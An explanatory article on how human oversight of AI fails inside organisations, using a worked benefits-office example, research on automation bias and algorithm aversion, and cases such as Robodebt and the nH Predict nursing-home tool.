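# Managing the risks of weak human oversight, automation bias and unclear accountability when an organisation uses AI

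## What is human oversight of AI, and how does it fail inside an organisation?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work of people whom an organisation has assigned to monitor an AI system and step in when it would otherwise cause harm. Welfare agencies, hospitals, banks and police forces use such systems to score, sort and recommend, and they commonly keep a person in the process as a safeguard. They hope that person will handle unusual cases better than the software, or weigh ethical considerations it leaves out. The law sometimes requires oversight, as the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk systems. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence that oversight reduces harm as mixed. In some settings operators have caught the errors of automated systems, and in others they have accepted wrong outputs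 or overruled right ones.

A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 applications a month. It has bought a tool that processes each application and recommends granting or refusing it. The office is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system in its own operations, and the company that developed the tool is the provider. The applicants are the affected persons, because the tool's output helps to decide their applications. Twenty staff, the reviewers, check the recommendations before any letter goes out.

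The tool is wrong in 5% of cases, which makes 500 wrong recommendations a month. Each reviewer works 20 days a month and has 375 minutes a day for review, which gives the whole team 150,000 minutes, or 15 minutes per application. A reviewer therefore handles 25 applications a day, of which one or two carry a wrong recommendation, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest. A reviewer overrides a recommendation by rejecting or changing it. The catch rate is the share of the 500 wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, and the false override rate is the share of the 9,500 correct ones that they wrongly change. Even a low false override rate matters, because each percentage point creates 95 new wrong decisions, while each percentage point of catch rate corrects only five.

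### Agency and oversight

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists "human agency and oversight" as the first of seven requirements. Under this requirement, AI systems should allow people to make informed decisions, and there should be proper ways to oversee the systems. The phrase comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a group of independent experts that the Commission set up in June 2018. After a pilot in the second half of 2019, the group published the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), a questionnaire that an organisation can use to assess itself.

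The questionnaire puts agency and oversight under separate headings. The agency questions cover how the system affects people's judgement, such as whether users might over-rely on it and whether they know that an algorithm produced the advice they see. The oversight questions cover arrangements such as training for the people who oversee the system, a stop button and a way to detect adverse effects. The benefits office could answer yes to every oversight question and still do badly on agency.

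*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) defines human agency as the capacity to make informed decisions. In a workplace, the definition also needs to include the ability to act on those decisions, because a reviewer who knows that an application was wrongly refused but is afraid to change the result cannot help the applicant. An organisation can create oversight by assigning someone the role, but that person has agency only if they can form a judgement and carry it out in practice, which formal permission does not guarantee.

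### Three arrangements

The expert group distinguishes three ways to arrange oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle. At the benefits office, a reviewer must approve the recommendation before any letter goes out. With a human on the loop, the tool would issue decisions by itself while a supervisor monitored it and could step in. The definition of this arrangement also covers intervention during the design cycle, but a deployer that buys a finished product can rarely intervene then. A human in command decides whether and how the organisation uses the system, considering its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects. The head of the office might decide not to use the tool for disability claims, or might switch it off.

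One organisation can have all three at once, and the labels are used inconsistently and can overlap. Kandikatla and Radeljić reserve the human on the loop for low-risk systems, a restriction absent from the expert group's definition. Their example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects a system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, which closely resembles a human in the loop. A deployer does better to write down who can do what, and when. A more serious difficulty is that the definitions describe what people can do, not whether they do it, so reviewers who approve every recommendation unread still count as being in the loop.

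### What oversight has to achieve

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a more demanding definition, which came out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Because the activity is deliberate, somebody must hold the role, with training and a place in the organisation; a caseworker who happens to spot a strange refusal is not performing oversight. Effectiveness is measured by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so having a reviewer does not by itself make oversight effective.

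Forms of oversight differ in how much people have to do. The least demanding is handover, where people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is more demanding, because people must identify inadequate output and decide whether to override it. The most demanding is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where people correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones unchanged, well enough that person and system together outperform either alone. The benefits office needs something close to synergy, because its reviewers could wrongly change some of the 9,500 correct recommendations.

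Oversight involves more than reviewing individual outputs, and Gaube and colleagues divide it into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a reviewer reverses a refusal. Systemic oversight deals with behaviour across many cases and leads to changes in the system, the task or the organisation. For example, an analyst might find that refusals of one group rose after an update and have the provider retrain the tool. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. One person may fill more than one of these roles.

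The systemic layer matters more than the head count suggests. Suppose 60 of the month's 500 errors fall on seasonal workers. Spread over 20 reviewers, that is three cases each, too few for any one reviewer to suspect a pattern, though an analyst with the whole month's cases may see it easily. Reviewers who talk to one another might also suspect it. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among professionals, developers and affected people, and that staff may be less likely to ask a colleague's advice when AI output appears certain. This is an opinion piece and the effect on any given office is conjecture, but a chart of reviewers and systems does leave out these relationships.

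### What a reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues set three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervention. These apply, for example, when a tool recommends refusing an applicant because it counted a one-off back payment of wages as monthly income. First, the information must be available. The reviewer cannot see the payment if the screen displays only a score. Second, she must detect the payment among everything else on the file. Third, she must interpret it correctly, which takes knowledge of the income rules.

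To intervene, she needs permission to change the recommendation, the skill to do so, a correct picture of the situation, willingness, and coordination with colleagues who share the task. The action must also be feasible at that moment. If an override takes 40 minutes of forms and the job allows 15 minutes per application, she can rarely use it in practice.

Reviewers correct a wrong recommendation only when all five preconditions hold. If each held for 90% of the 500 wrong recommendations, independently of the others, reviewers would correct 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of them, and about 205 wrong decisions would still go out every month. The 90% is an invented figure, and real preconditions are surely not independent (an overworked reviewer is likely to miss the payment and also to be put off by the forms). Depending on how the failures overlap, reviewers could correct anywhere between 50% and 90%.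 They can't correct a larger share than the weakest precondition allows, so fixing four preconditions does little if the fifth rarely holds.

Gaube and colleagues build partly on Sterz and colleagues, who hold that a person's oversight is effective if and only if that person meets four conditions:

1. Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button offers only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores overrides by default.
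2. Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
3. Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job too dull to hold anyone's attention.
4. Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other relevant interests their due.

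An organisation strongly influences whether its staff have fitting intentions. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says that staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system. Many still processed notices without proper review, under performance targets that put volume before accuracy. By contrast, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely, and connects self-control with stimulating tasks and autonomy.

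Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as jointly sufficient for moral responsibility, and they consider oversight effective when the overseer is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. A reviewer who lacks the power or knowledge to prevent a wrong refusal is no safeguard against it and, on this account, is not morally responsible for it either. An organisation that gives its reviewers too little time therefore cannot treat their signatures as an acceptance of moral blame, though Sterz and colleagues warn that legal responsibility varies. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given context, which deployers probably most want to know.

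### Five failures

Oversight that does not meet these conditions tends to fail in five ways inside an organisation. Each has an example from the benefits office.

1. Over-reliance, the acceptance of AI outputs that the reviewer should have rejected. A reviewer confirms a refusal without opening the payslips, which would have revealed the one-off payment.
2. Restricted agency. A reviewer sees the mistake and leaves it, because her manager questions everyone who overrides more than a few recommendations a week.
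3. Unclear authorship and accountability. The tool drafts a refusal letter, a reviewer signs it, and when the applicant complains, the reviewer, the office and the provider each point to one of the others.
4. No traceability for affected persons. An applicant receives a letter that cites "insufficient eligibility" and cannot learn that a tool was involved, what data it used or who checked the result.
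5. Unnoticed operating errors. After an update in March the tool leaves out one kind of housing cost, and the office hears of it in September from a charity.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself, is only one cause of over-reliance. A reviewer who has no time to open the file over-relies on the tool whether or not she has automation bias.

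### How one failure leads to another

Restricted agency can lead to over-reliance, since reviewers who expect trouble whenever they override a system have little reason to look for its mistakes. The conditions for this existed in Poland's public employment services, which used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the authority to override the category, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, insufficient training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

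Over-reliance then hides operating errors. If the office learns of wrong recommendations mainly through overrides, the tool's record will look perfect once reviewers stop overriding it. The rate of agreement is a poor guide to whether reviewers rely on the tool too much. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, and the EDPS says this figure raises questions about how independent their judgement was. That may be right, but reviewers at the benefits office who made no mistakes would also agree with their tool 95% of the time, because it is right that often. So would reviewers who overrode one application in twenty at random.

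Applicants know their own circumstances, so they could supply some of the missing knowledge. But an applicant who cannot find out that the tool misclassified her income has nothing specific to object to, so the error remains uncorrected.

Restricted agency also makes accountability less clear. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These feelings do not settle who should answer for a decision, but a reviewer who feels no part in an outcome is unlikely to take responsibility for it. Adding a second person may not help. When Gaube and colleagues tested their documentation template on a hiring process, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse across two formally designated overseers.

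Stricter accountability can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues expect it to make some reviewers more attentive, but they note that reviewers who must file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand if they have no good explanation for overriding it. At the benefits office, a form meant to hold reviewers accountable could therefore lead them to sign more wrong refusals.

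## Why do people accept wrong AI outputs, and how often?

Reviewers who accept a wrong AI recommendation have often checked less of the file than they would have without it, because the system had already given an answer and its earlier answers had been right. In experiments, people have accepted between about a tenth and well over half of wrong outputs. Much of this variation seems to come from differences in the participants, how often the system erred and what it displayed.

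### How acceptance builds up

A new reviewer at the benefits office opens the payslips on all 25 of her applications, and on a typical day the tool is right about 24 times. If its errors fall at random, more than one day in four has none (0.95²⁵ is about 28%). Even a perfect reviewer has to check 20 applications on average, which takes 300 minutes, to find one wrong recommendation. Relying on the recommendation is a shortcut, because it takes seconds to read and already gives her an answer.

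The reviewer turns her attention to work where it seems to do more good, such as waiting phone calls and letters. She also comes to overestimate the tool, because the wrong recommendations she misses look right to her. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases and she catches half of the errors, she will see errors in 2.5% of cases and conclude that the tool is right 97.5% of the time. She then has less reason to check, so she misses more errors and trusts the tool even more.

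*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments from fields such as aviation and medicine, and explains both complacency and automation bias through attention. Complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated system, appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. People withdraw attention from the task that seems to need it least. On this account, automation bias has much the same source. A person who follows a wrong recommendation may never have looked up the evidence against it, or may have looked without taking it in. The habit gets stronger the longer the system runs without a visible failure, and weakens after one occurs.

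An older explanation treats automation bias as a mental shortcut. The attentional account is compatible with that and helps explain why busy people take the shortcut more often. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a paper on language models, interprets the 2010 review as showing that people skip independent verification most when their mental load is high. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that the problem affected experts as well as novices, and that simple practice or training did not remove it. The benefits office therefore can't assume that its longest-serving reviewers are immune to it.

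### Commission, omission and other explanations

People can accept a wrong output in two ways. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines a commission error as following incorrect AI advice despite having contradictory information, and an omission error as failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. A reviewer commits a commission error when she confirms a refusal even though the payslips on file show that the tool misread them. She commits an omission error when the tool fails to flag that an applicant qualifies for a disability supplement and she does not check.

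Researchers label these errors differently. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied how people respond to the first failure after a run of correct outputs. They link incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, whereas the definitions above count both errors as automation bias. An office can use either set of labels as long as it looks for both errors. If it checks only flagged cases, it will not find any omissions.

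Anchoring is a related but separate effect, in which people start from a figure they have seen and adjust it too little. Suppose the tool puts an applicant's monthly income at €2,400 and the correct figure is €1,900. A reviewer with automation bias may never open the payslips, while an anchored reviewer may open them, do the sums and still settle on €2,200. She might have done the same if a colleague had suggested €2,400.

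It is also rational to accept some wrong outputs. Suppose a reviewer working alone would decide 90% of applications correctly and the tool 95%. Unless she can tell which recommendations are wrong, she makes fewer mistakes by accepting all of them than by relying on her own judgement. But she then catches none of the tool's errors, so the office gets nothing from her review. Accepting a wrong output is therefore weak evidence of bias by itself. The evidence is stronger if she had contradictory information that was quick to read, or if she had reached the right answer before she saw the tool's advice.

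### Experiments with alarms and scores

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was highly reliable but imperfect, and people without it did better at monitoring. Those who had it missed events when it failed to prompt them. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other indicators that were always correct. This is hard to explain as rational reliance, because better information was available.

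In one experiment, even very experienced radiologists were much less accurate when an AI suggestion was wrong than when it was right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a standard diagnostic category. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so they do not show how much worse the readers did than they would have done alone.

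Inexperience made a smaller difference in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study that recorded answers before and after the AI feedback. Across all participants, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 when it was incorrect. Students' accuracy rose by about as much when the AI was correct (13.0 points) but fell by twice as much when it was incorrect (9.6). *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* argues that junior staff have both the most to gain and the most to lose, but the radiography figures support only the claim about risk.

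### Trials with language models

Training does not seem to be enough to protect physicians from a language model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's unmodified recommendations, and the others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

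Assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians offered error-free AI advice averaged 84.9%, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If it lowered scores only on those three, the drop there was about 28 points.

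The trial had no group that worked without the model, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Other evidence suggests that flawed advice can be worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline.

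*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a dermatology experiment in which 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from medical sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing this material, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

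In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians abandoned their correct answer in 17 of these (35%). The cited passages seem to have made a large difference. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought at least one passage supported the wrong answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. Wrong answers with persuasive citations may have come from harder questions, where the physicians were less sure. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, so the physicians might have made some of the changes without the model.

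People accepted far fewer wrong outputs in a trial where errors were rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those the pathologist adopted the wrong prediction and became less accurate as a result. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. An organisation needs the second figure to know how well its reviewers catch errors.

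These harms can occur even when AI improves results on average. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians assisted by language models outperformed unassisted clinicians on several diagnostic measures, although the effects varied and the risk of publication bias was substantial. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of experts, treats the evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages automation bias as early, which seems fair given how small the trials are.

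### Hiring and lending

Medical experiments usually have a right answer, but decisions about jobs and loans also raise the question of whether the person in charge will stop a system from discriminating. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in three stages.

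First, 528 members of the public acted as the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and then played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how each applicant would perform. A "generic" model used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. A "fair" model left both out.

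Finally, each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had performed. About a third decided alone, a third saw grades from the fair AI and a third saw grades from the generic AI. The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference. Professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and not very likely to follow either. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

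Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The advice still changed whom they chose. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those advised by the fair AI showed no such preference, while those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women and also disadvantaged Italian applicants. A weak influence can have this effect if it pushes thousands of choices in the same direction, so an algorithm's bias can affect decisions even when people are, on average, averse to its advice.

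The professionals may still have reduced the discrimination. If the generic AI had made the choices alone, its preference for men would have had its full effect, but people who followed it only slightly more often than chance presumably weakened that effect. The experiment had no group in which the AI decided alone, so the size of any reduction is unknown. The result is evidence against the hope that overseers will resist a discriminatory system more than a fair one. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own policy blog, concludes more broadly that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

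The professionals also tended to choose the kinds of applicant they had earlier said they favoured, to about the same extent with either AI as without one. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than the software could. They also complained that nobody told them whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well, which left them little basis for deciding when to trust the AI.

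An experiment at the University of Washington found people more willing to follow a biased recommendation. *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, an article in the human resources trade publication HRD, reports that participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified. This may explain part of the contrast with the Joint Research Centre's result, because when credentials are equal, participants have no reason in the file to reject the AI's suggestion, and following it seems harmless.

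### Rejecting good advice

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the opposite problem, neglecting or underusing it, "disuse". Someone who studies only wrong outputs will not observe disuse, because it occurs when the system is right.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians that seems to show disuse. Access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, yet the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used those resources. Physicians with access to the model must have left much of its potential unused, although some may have asked it poor questions and never received the good advice. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues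 in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, whether it gave the first or the second opinion. Even in that trial, physicians and AI together did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

The dermatology experiment measured how often the same physicians rejected correct advice and accepted wrong advice. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the model was right, and in 61 of these (36%) the physician did not adopt the model's answer. Physicians gave up a correct answer for a wrong one at almost the same rate, 35%. But the model was right far more often than it was wrong, so physicians missed 61 correct answers by rejecting good advice and lost 17 by accepting bad advice.

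The imbalance is greater at the benefits office, where correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. If reviewers accept 38% of the wrong recommendations, they let through 190 wrong decisions a month. Overriding 2% of the correct ones would add another 190. The balance also depends on who is harmed, since a wrong refusal may leave a family without rent money, while a wrong grant costs the office money it may recover.

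Whether people more often accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones depends partly on the system's accuracy. The more often it is right, the more opportunities people have to overrule it wrongly, but a long run of correct outputs also makes them less likely to overrule anything. Accepting wrong outputs is the more likely problem among novices and, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, where an output is hard to verify independently. Rejecting good advice is more likely where people have strong preferences of their own or believe they know something the system doesn't. They are sometimes right about that, so the office cannot simply discourage overrides.

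A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that, on average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with that baseline, combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. This may be because people who know a task well are also better at recognising wrong advice. At the benefits office, adding reviewers to a tool that outperforms them could therefore lower accuracy, even if each reviewer catches some errors.

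### Why fluent text is different

An alarm shows a reviewer that something needs attention, and a score shows how likely or serious it is, but neither gives much of the reason, so she has to open the file to find it. A language model can produce a paragraph that names the income rule, cites the payslip and explains the refusal. After reading it, she may feel that she has already examined the evidence, although she has read only the tool's account of it.

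Omissions are also hard to notice in a written summary. A summary that leaves out the applicant's back payment still reads as complete, and nothing on the screen marks the gap. When an alarm fails to sound, by contrast, the reviewer at least knows that she has received no information.

*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that fluent language could increase automation bias by conveying more confidence than the output deserves, but found no study that had tested this directly. An experiment on skin conditions by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, now provides some evidence. It tested different kinds of explanation on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* lists four displays: a prediction with a confidence score, similar images, a heat map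 of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction, and a plain-language explanation from a language model.

For lay people, the generated text produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's university department, reports that the text improved their diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to its mistakes more than experienced doctors did. The lead author suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know, whereas beginners can treat it as part of the evidence.

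Expertise protected physicians less when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view. They deferred to it more, particularly when it came with generated text. This resembles anchoring, though the lead author calls it a form of automation bias, and the two are hard to separate here. The order matters for the benefits office because the tool's recommendation is normally the first thing on the screen.

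Adding sources or other explanations to an AI output does not reliably stop people from accepting it when it is wrong. In the dermatology experiment, physicians accepted wrong answers more often when they thought the citations were supportive. *AI Consilium* also cites work by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy even when it came with visual explanations, and by Umerenkov and colleagues, in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses but contained errors of their own. An explanation helps only if the reviewer can check it, and a well-written one may make the reviewer less inclined to check.

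### Why laboratory rates do not carry over to a workplace

The benefits office can't simply take a percentage from one of these experiments and multiply it by 500. The first reason is that the experimental systems erred at different rates from the office's tool, which errs in 5% of cases. Half of the cases in the trial by Qazi and colleagues contained planted errors, as did 30% of the mammograms after the trust-building phase. Someone who sees an error in every second case is more likely to become suspicious, so experiments like these might understate how often people accept errors at work. But the pathologists saw errors in only 2.3% of observations and adopted few of them. They were specialists doing familiar work, and the trials differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of rare errors.

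The dermatology session also took just 20 to 30 minutes, while an office reviewer sees about 500 recommendations a month for years. Trust and boredom build up over that time but hardly appear in a single session. Office reviewers also learn about errors differently. A reviewer might hear of a bad mistake through a complaint and distrust the tool for weeks afterwards.

Participants also lack ways of checking an answer that staff normally have. Chanda et al. told their physicians not to consult colleagues or textbooks, and the cases were written questions with no patient to examine. At work, a reviewer can phone the applicant. She may also have a queue of other applications and a manager who counts them, which no participant faced. Real stakes could make her more careful, or reluctant to depart from a recommendation that protects her from blame.

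Researchers use artificial settings because they need to know the right answer and control which outputs are wrong, and they can't ethically plant errors in the treatment of real patients. They may also lack access to real data. Aylin Caliskan, senior author on the University of Washington hiring experiment, told HRD that real hiring data are almost impossible to obtain because they are so sensitive.

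An experiment's comparisons are more likely to hold elsewhere than its absolute rates. Several experiments found that wrong advice makes people less accurate, that inexperienced people lose more accuracy, and that people defer more when they see the advice early. The benefits office therefore has reason to worry about a new reviewer who reads a fluent recommendation before she opens the file, but it can't predict how many errors she will miss. Its reviewers would accept 50 wrong recommendations a month at the pathologists' rate, and about 326 at the rate for physicians who thought a citation supported the wrong answer. The office's own number could lie outside that range.

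## When does a person who may override the system lack the power to do so?

An override button is of little use to a reviewer who lacks time, evidence, authority, a manager who tolerates disagreement, or the skill to decide a case without the tool. The organisation largely controls these through its staffing, software, job descriptions, targets and training, so replacing a timid reviewer with a bolder one may change very little.

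### Too little time

With 20 reviewers, the benefits office can spend 15 minutes on each application. Suppose it cuts the team to five because the tool seems reliable. Each reviewer still has the override button and the written right to use it, but now has 100 applications a day instead of 25 in the same 375 minutes, which leaves 3.75 minutes per application.

If a proper check takes 15 minutes, four times what the smaller team has for each application, the team can check 125 applications a day and must approve the other 375 almost unread. Unless reviewers have some way to pick out the files most likely to be wrong, they will properly examine only about 125 of the month's 500 wrong recommendations. Even reviewers with better judgement could not catch many more than that.

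Overriding takes time too. Suppose each override takes ten minutes to write up. In the larger team, a reviewer receives an average of 1.25 wrong recommendations a day, so correcting them all would take about 12 minutes. In the smaller team, she receives five, and correcting them would take 50 minutes, which is all the time she is allowed for 13 applications. A reviewer in the smaller team therefore has less time to find errors and more incentive not to find them.

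The office's logs would show approvals made in less time than it takes to read the payslips, and fewer overrides on days with long queues. Most of the remaining overrides would concern errors that a reviewer can spot at a glance. Average review times can hide the problem, because a reviewer who approves 90 applications in one minute each and spends 28.5 minutes on each of the other ten also averages 3.75 minutes.

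People suing the American health insurer Cigna allege a far more extreme case, in which a system called PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second (HEALTH CARE un-covered, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an advocacy newsletter's account of several lawsuits). If the alleged speed is right, no doctor could have read the files. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that Cigna plan members have asked a federal court in California to approve a class of three million people.

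### Missing information

A reviewer who cannot see the evidence cannot justify an override, even with a few extra minutes. Suppose the tool takes an applicant's rent from a housing register that reviewers are not allowed to open. A reviewer who doubts the figure can ask another department for the record, but it takes three days to arrive and the decision is due today. She can still press the override button, but she has no evidence to enter in the box for her reason.

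If reviewers could see only some of an applicant's documents, nearly all their overrides would concern errors in those documents. Some reviewers would phone applicants or keep private notes to make up for the missing information. Complaints would succeed because of records the office already held when it made the decision. A manager could test whether missing information is the obstacle by giving reviewers the complete file for some applications they had approved and asking whether they would still approve them.

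### No authority to stop or change the outcome

A reviewer may have the power to change one recommendation but not to delay a decision or stop the tool. If an update makes the tool leave out a housing cost, she can correct the 25 files assigned to her but not the same error in the other 475. In some offices, her override only sends the case to a supervisor, who can restore the original recommendation without explaining why.

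A reviewer may also have more power to override the system in one direction than the other. If a reviewer can confirm a refusal alone but needs a second signature to change it to a grant, wrongful refusals are harder to correct than wrongful grants. To detect a lack of authority, an organisation can look for notes in which reviewers disagree with recommendations they approved, and for unanswered requests to pause the tool. It can also compare how many overrides reviewers entered with how many changed the letter to the applicant.

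### Targets and sanctions that reward agreement

A reviewer with enough time, the full file and formal authority may still expect trouble if she disagrees with the tool. A speed target indirectly discourages disagreement, since agreeing is usually the fastest way to finish a case. A limit on overrides restricts disagreement directly. If the office allows reviewers to override no more than 2% of recommendations, they can make 200 changes a month. Even if every change corrects a real error, 300 wrong decisions still go out.

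Override rates would then bunch just below the limit. Agreement with the tool would jump in the month the target changed, even though the tool was no more accurate, and warnings would tend to go to the staff who overrode it most. A dispute in the United States over a tool called nH Predict is partly about targets of this kind.

### The nH Predict case

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme, mainly for older people, and Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide its benefits. When a patient leaves hospital for a nursing facility, the plan pays only while she meets certain conditions, such as needing skilled care every day. The company naviHealth manages these stays for several insurers. It began working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. Its tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay and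 what she will need afterwards. According to The Hospitalist's summary of the complaint in a later lawsuit, the tool's database covers six million patients.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, investigated the tool in 2023. According to company documents that STAT obtained and Ars Technica described, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One told STAT that the company fired her for missing it and for falling behind on her paperwork.

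On a 16-day estimate, 3% is about half a day and 1% is less than four hours. STAT describes the 1% figure as an overall target in its account of the series, which the Online Journalism Awards published. If that means an average across many patients, a case manager could let one patient stay four days longer than estimated, but her other patients would have to leave a combined total of about four days early.

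The physicians above the case managers may not have corrected for this. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2024), in its account of the STAT series, says that naviHealth's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time. Ross and Herman obtained one patient's records, in which a naviHealth medical director cited the algorithm's estimate of 16.6 days when asserting that the patient no longer qualified for coverage. Payment was denied two days later. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, so her records are only indirect evidence about UnitedHealth's patients.

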